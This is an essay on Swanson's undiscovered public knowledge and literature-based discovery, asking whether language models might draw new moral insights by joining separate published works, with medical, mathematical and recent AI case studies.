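# Undiscovered public knowledge as a model for moral insight from AI

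## What undiscovered public knowledge is and why it bears on moral insight

Undiscovered public knowledge consists of claims that published works jointly imply, but that none of them states and nobody has pointed out in print. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the term in 1986. In his first case, one set of medical articles showed that dietary fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, and a second set suggested that such changes might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson explained in *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (1990) that the combined arguments support conclusions that neither literature supports alone. Researchers now call the systematic, usually computer-aided search for such claims literature-based discovery.

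Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The idea of undiscovered public knowledge bears on whether one of them could reach a moral insight that its human sources had not put into words.

One reason to doubt that AI can offer moral insight is that a model's answers to moral questions come from what people have written about them, so at best it returns what they already wrote. The factual premise of this circularity objection is mostly sound. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) observes that current research relies largely on "teaching" models about human morality. Even the alternative it tests, in which a model labels moral examples for itself, starts from a model that learned from human text. Kenward and Sinclair argued in *Machine morality and moral progress* (2021) that building an artificial moral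 system at all means choosing which of several human value sets to put into it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models match human judgments. On such a test, a sound moral claim that every human judge had missed would score as a mistake. Some of the matching may also be shallow. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

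Swanson's result looks like a counterexample to that inference, because he used only published material to reach a conclusion that had not been published. The objection confuses what a body of text states with what it implies. Euclid's postulates fit on one page and in a sense already contain every theorem of his geometry, yet mathematicians spent centuries discovering those theorems.

A defender of the objection could instead argue that a model takes from human writing both the premises it combines and the standards by which it selects combinations. If much of that writing is morally mistaken, combining its pieces will spread the mistakes. Swanson had some protection against this because whether fish oil helps patients doesn't depend on what the articles claim. It is much less clear what would provide such protection in ethics, and Swanson's example alone doesn't settle the question.

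### Public and private knowledge

The phrase "undiscovered knowledge" makes sense if knowledge can exist in records as well as in people's heads. The library theorist Patrick Wilson argued in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that the public stock of knowledge is both less and more than the sum of what individuals know. It is less because people leave much of what they know unpublished. It is more because a discovery from a hundred years ago can still be part of what is known about the world even if no one now alive has looked at the records of it.

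In Wilson's example, somebody once knew the thing. Swanson's claim goes further, since the knowledge he meant may never have been in anyone's head. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser's review of the first ten years of the work, relies on the philosopher Karl Popper for this idea. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper treated the products of human thought as a world of their own, distinct from physical things and states of mind, which he called World 3. People made this world, but it can contain things that no living person knows. *Popperova epistemologija i informacijska znanost*, by Tuđman, says that some information scientists tried to found their subject on two theses about World 3, its autonomy and its independence from people.

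The model needs only the assumption that a set of sentences can support another sentence before anyone notices, which is much weaker than Popper's contentious metaphysics. Moral sentences can also support others in this way. Suppose one writer argues that nobody may punish a person for what he could not avoid, and another argues that a certain class of debtors could not avoid default. Together, their claims support the conclusion that nobody may punish those debtors for defaulting, whether or not either writer is right.

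Undiscovered public knowledge differs from several related kinds of knowledge. One is forgotten knowledge, which Bawden (2004) discusses in *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*. The best-known example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas, which he reported in 1865 and published in 1866, and which biologists then largely ignored until about 1900. Mendel's paper contained his results in full, so later biologists had only to read it. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, also distinguishes lost knowledge, proprietary knowledge that institutions keep to themselves, and tacit knowledge that people gain by experience and cannot write down. Combining published texts cannot recover knowledge that was never in them, and this limit matters more for ethics than for pharmacology.

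### Complementary literatures and why nobody joins them

Two literatures are complementary if together they support a conclusion that neither supports alone. In the simplest pattern, one literature reports that A influences B and another reports that B influences C. B is the linking term, and someone who reads both literatures can suspect that A influences C. Two literatures are noninteractive if neither cites the other and no third publication cites both. Swanson and Smalheiser reason that when two literatures are both complementary and noninteractive, nobody may know of the connection between A and C.

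Noninteraction is only a clue, though, because two of the seven cases that Swanson and Smalheiser had collected by 1996 involve literatures that were already in contact. Researchers had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but had not reported an indirect link suggesting that it could also worsen patients' cognition. Similarly, rival schools of moral philosophy often cite each other, but this does not show that they have found everything that follows from combining their work.

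Such links go unnoticed because of how scholars cope with growth. When a literature gets too big to follow, they split it into specialties, and then split those again, so that each stays manageable while their number rises. The number of possible connections rises much faster. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Elicit estimates that on the order of 100 million papers have been published, which gives roughly five quadrillion pairs of papers. Almost all of these pairs are worthless, so Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD, describe the task as filtering for the few combinations that are new, plausible and worth a scientist's time.

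Moral writing divides along similar lines and along some that medicine mostly lacks. Religious communities, legal systems and languages each keep their own canon, and a judge in one country has little reason to read the casuistry (case-by-case moral reasoning) of another country's clergy. It is therefore easy to believe that these bodies of writing are isolated, but harder to believe that they complement each other. Swanson compared the record to a puzzle with pieces that different people had designed separately. *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface* (Smalheiser, Torvik and colleagues, 2006) quotes his claim that "independently created pieces of knowledge can harbor an unseen, unknown, and unintended pattern". He attributed such patterns to the connectedness of the physical and biological world, which means that accurate reports on different parts of it will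 tend to link up. Two moral traditions may have no such connected world behind them, which is one of the main ways the analogy could fail.

### Five forms of hidden knowledge

The chain from A through B to C is only one way that knowledge can remain undiscovered. Roy Davies listed five in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (1989), a review published three years after Swanson's first papers. The list below follows his distinctions, but the examples are invented except in the third case.

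1. A hidden refutation or qualification of a hypothesis. A nutritionist proposes that a certain vitamin prevents colds, unaware that a naval doctor's old report on ships' rations describes crews who took it and caught just as many.
2. An undrawn conclusion from two or more premises. A botanist writes that a plant dies in salty soil and a hydrologist writes that one district's irrigation water grows saltier every year. Neither writes that the plant will disappear from the district.
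3. The cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests. Doctors in different places publish similar case reports, which Smalheiser and colleagues discuss as material too varied for ordinary statistical pooling. Each report proves little, but several of them point to something real.
4. A solution to an analogous problem. Grocers have a method for selling stock before it spoils, and a blood bank that throws away expired donations has never heard of it.
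5. A hidden correlation between factors. One agency publishes the lead content of drinking water by town, another publishes school results by town, and nobody has put the tables side by side.

Most of these patterns have a moral counterpart. A case described in one literature can refute a principle defended in another. Premises from different authors can entail a conclusion that none of them drew. Many court decisions, each based on its own facts, can together provide evidence for a principle that no judge stated. A community that has worked out how to divide an inheritance fairly may have solved another community's problem about dividing water. Hidden correlations fit least well because they require measured quantities and yield facts, which bear on a moral question only when combined with a normative premise, meaning a statement about what is good, right or required. The list is useful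 because it widens the comparison beyond Swanson's own pattern. Even if chains of influence are rare in ethics, there may still be many unnoticed counterexamples.

### Moral insight

From here on, a moral insight means a moral claim or distinction that is new to its audience, supported by reasons, and understood by the people who accept it. For example, someone who first sees the distinction between forgiving a wrong and excusing it has learned something, even before deciding what to do about any particular wrong.

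The first element of the definition covers two different achievements, since a claim can be new to one reader or new to the record. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the moral considerations that people and eleven models raised about the same cases. It looked closely at 100 of the 500 cases, where considerations raised only by people seemed most concentrated. Even there, the models raised 5,748 considerations with no human match, while people raised 2,542 with no match from a model. The models' surplus was largest under the heading of practical wisdom, while people were more often ahead on consequences specific to the case. The models could therefore have told these people something new to them, which is valuable because most moral learning consists of hearing what others already knew. But a consideration that one annotator left out may already appear in many books, so the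 count gives no evidence that any of the models' considerations were new to the record.

Only the stronger kind of novelty answers the circularity objection, and it is hard to establish even in medicine. Swanson and Smalheiser concede that nobody can tell whether a connection has privately occurred to someone, so they ask only whether any printed evidence shows that it has. But as Davies warned in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information* (1990), some inferences will look new only because the literature that already suggested them was missing from the database or the searcher failed to retrieve it. The risk is surely greater in ethics, where authors can make the same point in the vocabulary of rights, virtue or sin, and a search for one will miss the others.

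### The argument by analogy

With these terms in place, the case for expecting moral insight from language models runs as follows:

1. Scientific publications sometimes jointly imply a claim that none of them states, and a reader who joins them can find it without making any new observation.
2. This produced discoveries because four conditions held: the record contained pieces that nobody had joined, joining them lent the new claim some support, researchers could check the result, and people could come to understand it.
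3. The same four conditions hold for human moral writing.
4. Language models can do the joining.
5. Therefore language models can draw from human moral writing moral insights that no part of it states.

The argument does not require a model to invent a moral concept. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose account of creativity Elicit applies to language models, distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining known ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing space of ideas, and transforming that space. Swanson's discoveries are of the first kind. Someone who believes that real moral progress always requires transformation, so that nobody could have stated the better view in the old terms, will find the conclusion true but rather unimportant.

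Premise 3 bears most of the weight, and the sections that follow test its four conditions.

The first question is whether moral thought still contains many related pieces that no one has connected. It may not, because moral philosophy is a small field compared with biomedicine, and its best readers have been comparing authors for more than two thousand years, so they have probably made the easy connections. But there are a great many possible combinations, and few of those readers knew the case law or social science of their own day, let alone that of other countries.

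Even in science, joining two claims gives only weak support to the conclusion. "A influences B" and "B influences C" do not entail that A influences C, because the effect may be too small to matter or something else may cancel it. Swanson and Smalheiser say their purpose is to call attention to an association, and they don't claim to have proved one. A shared word can also link unrelated claims. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the filters that Swanson and Smalheiser built into their software against such links. Ethics would need its own filters. In a hospital's consent policy, "autonomy" means roughly that the patient decides, whereas for Kant it is the will giving itself a law, so an argument that relies on the shared word to get from one to the other fails.

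Smalheiser and colleagues note that the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more interesting it is and, other things equal, the less likely it is to be true. In moral argument, when two accepted premises lead to a conclusion that people find monstrous, they often keep rejecting the conclusion and give up a premise. Combining the premises has still taught them something, though it is a hidden refutation in Davies's sense rather than a new moral truth.

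The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking insights. Bekhuis stresses that a medical hypothesis drawn from the literature still needs independent experimental tests, such as clinical trials, but no trial can show that a promise is binding. Good arguments alone are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its arguments made its verdicts steadier but did not improve its moral judgment.

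The last condition is more demanding in ethics than in medicine. One definition of discovery that Elicit quotes already requires the result to be intelligible as well as new and plausible. But a patient with Raynaud's syndrome can take fish oil on her doctor's advice and get whatever benefit there is without knowing anything about blood viscosity. If a person stops treating someone unfairly because a machine told him to, he may be acting rightly, but he will not recognise the next case unless he can see what was unfair about this one.

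## How Swanson joined separate literatures and how his claims were tested

*Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (Aamot, 2014) reports that Swanson found his first case, the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, by accident, before he had a method. He then looked for more cases using ordinary database searches, which meant reading hundreds of papers. To shorten the work, he and Neil Smalheiser, a paediatrics researcher at the same university, wrote a program called Arrowsmith.

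### The ABC procedure

Arrowsmith works on titles from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical papers. C stands for the problem, A for something that might cause or relieve it, and B for whatever links them. (Many later papers swap A and C.) Swanson and Smalheiser describe a search that goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a problem C, such as migraine.
2. Find a candidate literature A. The searcher can bring a guess, such as magnesium, or pick one from a list that Arrowsmith produces.
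3. Search MEDLINE for titles containing "migraine" and for titles containing "magnesium", save them as two files, and list every word that occurs in both.
4. Strike out the words on a stoplist, about 5,000 words that would link almost any two medical papers. The words left over are the possible linking terms, B.
5. Read the linked papers. Arrowsmith sets out the titles from both files that share a word, and the searcher works out whether the claims in one group bear on the claims in the other.
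6. Check the citations to see whether the two literatures are noninteractive.

The program produces its own candidates for A by extending the word search one stage further. It first selects words that are more frequent in titles on migraine than in MEDLINE as a whole, and the searcher deletes the unpromising ones. The program then finds titles containing each remaining word, collects the new words in those titles, and ranks them by how many linking terms connect them to migraine.

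A shared word shows that two papers mention the same thing, but not what either claims about it. The survey *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) reverses both findings in the fish oil case, describing Raynaud's patients as having unusually thin blood and linking fish oil to thick blood. The two errors cancel out, so fish oil still looks like a remedy. With only one of them, it would have looked harmful, although the linking term would have been the same. Two moral texts can likewise share the word "mercy" while one recommends it to judges and the other warns them against it.

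### Why the search starts from a problem

Nobody could examine every pair of literatures. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n literatures, so doubling n roughly quadruples the number of pairs. MEDLINE's 8 million records in 1996 made about 32 trillion pairs of papers, and a reader who gave each pair one minute would need some 60 million years. Conclusions that need three literatures are even harder to search for exhaustively, since just a thousand specialties form about 166 million triples.

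Starting from one problem leaves only n − 1 pairs to examine, or 999 instead of 499,500 for a thousand specialties. This reduces the work less than it appears to. Aamot cites Wren and colleagues (2004), who pointed out that most concepts in the literature connect to any other within a few steps. A search two steps out from migraine therefore returns a large part of the vocabulary, and the hard part is deciding which candidates to read about first.

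Researchers call the search open discovery when the searcher has only the problem and A is unknown, and closed discovery when the searcher has both A and C and wants the links between them. Someone who asks what ocean acidification might lead to is doing open discovery. If she already suspects that it reduces phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the sea, and asks how, she is doing closed discovery. Bekhuis notes that closed discovery also relaxes the requirement that the two literatures be unconnected, because a few papers may well mention a suspected connection already.

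Wren (2004) says in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* that Swanson did not use open discovery for fish oil or for migraine. If so, his two best-known successes show that someone who already suspects a connection can find unnoticed support for it in print. They are much weaker evidence that open discovery, which starts without a suspected connection, will find anything good. The more ambitious hopes for moral insight from AI also require open discovery, because if a person supplies two ideas and the model can only fill in the links between them, the interesting part comes from the person.

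### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In an attack of Raynaud's, the small arteries of the fingers tighten, usually in the cold, and blood stops flowing. Medical papers had reported that patients' blood could be abnormally viscous, or thick, and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, tended to clump. Papers on fish oil had reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in oily fish, reduces both. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* gives blood viscosity and platelet clumping as linking terms in Swanson's case.

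A typical paper from that half is *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet* (1980). Seven healthy men ate a mackerel diet for a week, and afterwards their platelets clumped less in response to a low dose of collagen. The background to the experiment was heart disease in Greenland, not the cold fingers of Raynaud's syndrome. In 1986, Swanson combined findings from both halves and inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

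Medical researchers tested the idea within a few years. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial with 32 patients, some with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and others with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness. The researchers randomly assigned them to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, in room air and in water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long an attack took to begin. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks.

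In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. In five of the eleven patients with primary Raynaud's who took fish oil, and one of the nine who took olive oil, the researchers could bring on an attack at the start but not at the six- or twelve-week visit. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

Swanson and Smalheiser reasonably regard this as a successful prediction, but the support is modest. The groups were tiny, and the trial report gives a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five patients with one, whereas Fisher's exact test, a common choice for groups of this size, gives about 0.16. Nothing in the chain through blood viscosity suggested that the benefit would be limited to primary Raynaud's. The main results concern finger pressure and the onset of attacks, so even if fish oil works, the trial does not show that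 it works by thinning the blood.

### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involved spreading depression, a wave of suppressed nerve activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit such waves, and they may play a part in migraine. Another involved epilepsy, because researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and other papers associated epilepsy with migraine. The eleven connections may amount to fewer than eleven pieces of evidence, because these two may both reflect the fact that nerve cells short of magnesium become too excitable. If so, the two together should count for little more than one.

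The magnesium and migraine literatures weren't completely separate. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson recalls that he had found and discussed a few earlier papers linking magnesium directly to migraine. Three of them had been cited only twice in total before 1988. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited them, and all but two of those also cited Swanson. So part of his work on migraine was reviving forgotten knowledge, and it seems to have succeeded.

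By 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported low magnesium in people with migraine or some improvement when patients took supplements. Later work has described a likely mechanism. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders* explains that magnesium blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein on nerve cells that contributes to pain transmission and to spreading depression. It also cites studies that found less magnesium in the blood, saliva and spinal fluid of people with migraine.

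The evidence that taking magnesium prevents migraine attacks is mixed, and low magnesium in patients is not enough to show that it does. Of two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996, one found fewer attacks with magnesium and the other found no benefit. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium probably effective for prevention, although the Academy later retired that guideline. Researchers are still pooling the trials. *Magnesium*, a 2026 review, lists among its key references a 2025 meta-analysis of dietary supplements for preventing migraine. The magnesium hypothesis has proved worth testing, but nearly forty years of work have not established magnesium as a cure.

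### The seven cases together

The ten-year review by Swanson and Smalheiser covers seven cases.

| A and C | One link between them | What had followed by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's disease (1986) | Blood viscosity | A trial found a benefit |
| Magnesium deficiency and migraine (1988) | Spreading depression | More than twelve groups reported supporting results |
| Arginine, an amino acid, and somatomedin C, a growth factor (1990) | Growth hormone | Medical researchers proposed a trial |
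| Dietary magnesium and neurological disease (1994) | Damage from overstimulated nerve cells | Swanson and Smalheiser called for research |
| Indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease (1995) | A possible harm to cognition | They alerted neuroscientists |
| Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease (1995) | Antioxidant activity | They offered explanations for a known association |
| Phospholipases, a family of enzymes, and sleep (1996) | Substances that promote sleep and also stimulate the enzymes | They suggested laboratory experiments |

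According to the review's abstract, researchers corroborated the hypotheses "in several cases", but the review describes supporting results only for fish oil and for magnesium in migraine. Four of the other five hypotheses were at most two years old, so the lack of other supporting results does not show that the method failed. Still, the case for the method rested on two successful hypotheses, both of which Swanson had published by 1988.

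### Why a chain of influences proves so little

Swanson and Smalheiser had good reason to claim no more than an association worth investigating. Suppose A correlates with B and B correlates with C, and write the two correlations as r₁ and r₂. The correlation between A and C can then lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If the correlation between A and B and the correlation between B and C are both 0.5, which many medical researchers would consider strong, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. So more of A may go with less of C, even though more of A goes with more of B and more of B goes with more of C. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive correlation between A and C only when their squares add up to more than 1, for example when both are above about 0.71.

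The inference can also get the causes wrong. Thick blood in Raynaud's patients might result from the disease, or from something else that causes both, and then thinning it would not help their fingers. The findings may also come from different kinds of people. The men who ate mackerel were healthy, so it took a trial to find out what fish oil does for patients.

Even when every link is sound, two chains between the same A and C can imply opposite effects. Indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but it might also make patients' cognition worse through the link that Swanson and Smalheiser found. That link was a reason for caution about a hopeful finding, but only a study of patients taking the drug could show which effect is larger.

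Moral arguments may need this kind of connection between separate literatures more often than they need new principles. Suppose a charity shows that inspecting poor families' homes helps it direct food to those who need it most. Someone who has read about dignity, in a literature that never mentions food aid, may see why families find the inspections humiliating. This doesn't refute the charity's figures, but it is something else to weigh when deciding whether to continue the inspections.

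### How researchers test the search itself

A clinical trial tests one hypothesis, but judging a search system requires knowing what it would find in general. For a long time, researchers mostly checked whether a system could repeat Swanson's discoveries. Bekhuis says they did this because clinical researchers had independently validated much of Swanson's work, and because the only other agreed standard was expert opinion.

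Repeating a discovery is easier when the developer knows the answer. Weeber and colleagues (2001) built a system that recovered Swanson's links between fish oil and Raynaud's and between magnesium and migraine. But Aamot reports that the system's language software treated "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as a mention of magnesium, which made the migraine result look better than it was.

Results also depend heavily on how a system ranks its candidates. When Wren ranked candidates by the number of links they shared with the problem, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. Under a statistical measure of association they dropped to 1,512th and 458th, and few searchers would read that far. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* (2014) ranked magnesium first for migraine using only records from before 1988, but it did so under the best of the settings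 it tried, and someone starting from a new problem has no known answer to show which settings are best. Wren objected to testing systems against Swanson's discoveries at all, because doing so presumes that Swanson's way of finding hidden relationships was the correct one.

The alternative is time-slicing, in which researchers hide every paper published after a certain date, run the system on the older ones, and count how many of its suggestions appear in the hidden papers. Bekhuis proposed a similar test in 2006, with well-established findings as the target. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2009) then did what Aamot calls the first systematic quantitative evaluation of the field's techniques. They split MEDLINE at a cut-off date and counted a suggestion as correct if its two terms appeared together in any later document.

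Precision is the share of suggestions that prove correct, and recall is the share of the later connections that the system suggested. The most precise technique, which looked for terms that regularly occur together, had a precision of 8.8 per cent, or about one correct suggestion in eleven, and a recall of about 54 per cent. Another technique, which weights terms by how characteristic they are of a set of documents, had a recall of 88 per cent, but only about one suggestion in 44 was correct. Counting the linking terms ranked candidates better than a more elaborate measure that Swanson had devised.

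It is hard to say whether these figures are too high or too low. Two terms can appear in the same paper without anyone having discovered anything, which inflates the figures, but a true connection that nobody has written about yet counts as a mistake, which lowers them. Aamot, citing Kostoff (2007), adds that it is very difficult to verify that nobody had made a discovery before the cut-off date.

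Time-slicing measures how well a system anticipates what people will write next. This is a tolerable proxy for truth in medicine, where experiments rule out many false hypotheses, but it would be a poor one in ethics. If researchers hid all moral writing after 1750, a system would score well for anticipating the case against slavery, and just as well for anticipating the racial theories that later writers used to defend it.

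### Did discoveries follow?

A sceptic can point out that the field has relied on its first successes. The survey by Kastrin and colleagues, published almost forty years after the fish oil paper, still uses that paper as the seminal example. Bekhuis thought that Swanson's successors were perhaps too respectful of his methods, since they nearly always studied a disease, searched MEDLINE and evaluated their systems by replicating his findings. Smalheiser acknowledges in the OECD essay that most of the research has come from computer science, information science and bioinformatics, and has largely concerned method, such as whether to take linking terms from titles, abstracts or full texts.

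Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, traced who had cited Swanson and for what purpose. Information scientists had taken considerable notice of him. Biomedical authors, who were best placed to use his results, had cited him rarely, and with dismissive qualifications when they did. Spasser describes this as failed communication between disciplines, which is the problem Swanson's theory concerns.

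The citations that Swanson later counted are a partial answer, because they suggest that people working on magnesium and migraine did read him. There have also been new proposals, though these are not yet discoveries. Bekhuis reports that Weeber and colleagues found evidence in the literature that thalidomide, which is notorious for causing birth defects, might treat four further conditions, including chronic hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis. In *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (2017), Smalheiser writes that laboratory investigators have used the ABC model successfully to analyse their own findings and hypotheses, but that most scientists still don't know that free tools for it exist. He helped build one of those tools, so his word alone should not settle the matter, but low use would explain why there are few discoveries.

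In a 2012 paper that Aamot summarises, Smalheiser also argued that the usual method, chaining together explicit relations, will find connections close to existing knowledge and miss the radical ones. He thought human discoverers tend to work with analogies and abstract similarities. If he is right, the field's modest record is evidence against one narrow kind of search, and the other forms of hidden knowledge that Davies described remain largely untested.

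The procedure has also always depended on the person running it. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognising complementary literatures takes a high level of subject expertise, and that the meanings of ordinary language were an obstacle to automating more of the work. They designed their software to help people see connections. Kastrin and colleagues still count the reliance on experts to judge relevance, refine results and validate hypotheses among the main barriers to progress.

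## What language models add to joining scientific results

Arrowsmith could show that two titles shared a word, but a person had to work out what the papers claimed and whether the claims fitted together. A language model can do more of this work by matching passages that express one idea in different vocabularies, carrying an inference from one text to the next, and writing out the resulting hypothesis in full sentences. Kastrin and colleagues point out that earlier systems also relied on controlled vocabularies, the standard lists of terms that librarians use to index papers, which limited searches to fields with good lists, chiefly biomedicine. Language models don't need such lists. Kastrin and colleagues also cite evidence that most published hypotheses in the social sciences would fit the framework too.

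### Matching ideas across vocabularies

Some of the best examples come from mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them and marks each one open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), a report by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, describes using the company's GPT-5 model to look for published solutions to every problem marked open.

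Erdős Problem #515 is whether, for a certain type of function f, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. GPT-5 found the answer in a decades-old paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The paper deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Since λ log|f| is subharmonic, it can replace F, which turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ). Someone searching for the wording of the problem would probably have missed the paper.

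For part of Problem #750, the model also supplied a missing step. The question was whether a certain kind of infinite network exists in which, among any m points, nearly half have no links to one another. A published paper had shown that a network of this kind exists in which nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 found the paper and observed that the larger group is big enough to settle the question. The step is easy, but older search engines would not have taken it.

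A search across moral traditions would need both abilities, because those traditions also use different vocabularies and a relevant text may stop one step short of the answer.

### A discovery agent at work

In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a biomedical discovery agent, a language model that can call other programs and use their output. Its database holds about 10.6 million claims of the form "this chemical treats that disease", drawn from 8.9 million papers published before 2024. Given two items, the agent must propose a new relation between them and explain it. Their worked example pairs heavy metals with diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes.

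1. The agent looks for any recorded relation between the two and finds none.
2. It proposes that heavy metals cause the disease by producing oxidative stress and inflammation, which damage the blood vessels of the retina.
3. It then switches to the role of evaluator, searches for a recorded causal link, finds none, and treats the empty result as a sign that the hypothesis is new.
4. It searches for papers on both subjects, again without success, and widens the search to heavy metals, diabetes and oxidative stress. This returns five papers.
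5. It turns to their abstracts for support. The evaluator's job is to score the hypothesis out of 100 and suggest improvements, after which the agent can revise it.

The linking term here is oxidative stress, which the agent named before retrieving any papers. It must have drawn on what the model learned in training and only then looked for published support, whereas Swanson got his linking terms from the papers themselves. Starting with a guess is faster, but it also makes it easier to collect evidence for the guess and overlook evidence against it. The empty result in step 3 is weak evidence because the search covered only the heading "Metals, Heavy", and papers that mention cadmium or lead may be indexed under other headings. This is closed discovery, since the agent starts with both ends of the chain.

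Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, tried to make the reasoning easier to trace. They trained a small model on chains of medical papers, each citing the one before, to tell whether a paper depends on its predecessor or merely cites it. Training raised the model's score for spotting broken chains by 22 percentage points on average. The score for how well the literature supported its hypotheses rose much less, from 0.305 to 0.327. Because the method follows citations, it cannot reach noninteractive literatures, where Swanson found his best material.

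*FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Swanson's idea. The system it describes can link a solution in one paper to a question in another when neither cites the other. But all 26,917 of the system's papers come from five AI conferences, so the literatures it connects are already closely related. Its novelty scores combine how far a hypothesis lies from earlier papers with how often people cite similar recent ones, and a language model rates the hypothesis's quality. Neither the scores nor the ratings show whether a hypothesis is true.

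### Predicting what two papers lead to

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models perform the joining step alone. They collected 17,839 papers and used a language model to identify two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas each paper combined. The model under test reads summaries of the two parents and has to predict the later paper's main insight. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then rates how similar this answer is to the actual insight, from 1 to 10. As a check, two doctoral students rated 60 answers, and Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with theirs.

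Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75. According to the scoring guide, an answer in this range has the right topic but misses the core contribution. The far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers closer to the real insight. They trained it only on computational linguistics papers from before July 2023 and tested it on later papers from eight fields. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, scored 34 per cent higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which would put it around 6.4.

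The low scores are striking because the test leaves out the part that was hardest for Swanson. The models start with two parent papers that somebody already found worth combining, so they don't have to pick them from millions of pairs. But the test is also too strict, since two papers can lead to several good ideas and the judge rewards only the published one. As with time-slicing, a high score means that a model can anticipate what researchers will write. GIANTS-4B's gains do suggest that joining results is partly a skill that a model can learn in one field and use in another, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to apply it to ethics.

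### A prediction about immune cells

Laboratory evidence is scarcer. In one case that Bubeck and colleagues describe, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro a figure from an experiment his laboratory had done several years earlier. His team had grown human T cells, a type of immune cell, with 2-deoxy-D-glucose (2-DG), a compound that interferes with how cells use sugar. One type of inflammatory cell had become more numerous, and the team had never worked out why. The model proposed that this happened mainly because 2-DG disrupted the attachment of sugars to proteins, which affected signalling through the interleukin-2 receptor, rather than because the cells were short of energy. It suggested adding mannose, a sugar that should restore the attachment, to see whether the effect disappeared.

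The model predicted from a second, unpublished figure that CAR-T cells (T cells engineered to attack cancer) would kill more cancer cells in the laboratory after brief exposure to 2-DG. Unutmaz's team had already found this but had not published it.

The model could not have read that result, so this is better evidence than repeating a famous discovery would be. But the experiment came before the prediction, and the person who judged the prediction already knew the answer. Bubeck and colleagues sensibly present the case as a rediscovery. It is also unclear how much of the explanation was new, since the mechanism behind an unpublished result may already be in print. Unutmaz found the explanation valuable and not obvious, but he writes that the team still has to do several of the suggested experiments before publishing.

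### Finding, joining and adding ideas

Reports that AI has "solved" a problem can refer to three different achievements. The system may have found an answer that was already in print, as GPT-5 did for Problem #515. It may have joined published results to reach a claim that none of them states. Or it may have come up with an idea that combining published results could not have supplied. Only the second is undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense.

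*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) gives an example of joining, in which a Gemini model worked on an open question about Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The model restated the question in terms of probability distributions on a sphere, which let it use theorems from a different branch of mathematics.

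The Erdős problems are the best evidence on how often each outcome occurs, because each problem has a fixed statement and a public record of what people know about it. In autumn 2025, the website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The GPT-5 searches found published solutions to ten of these and significant partial progress on ten more. One solution, to Problem #1043, was a brief side comment in a paper whose main supporting argument was in an earlier article in German. In these cases the model recovered forgotten knowledge. The team also reports that the model made one modest new contribution, an idea that settled Problem #848 when combined with suggestions from three people on the website.

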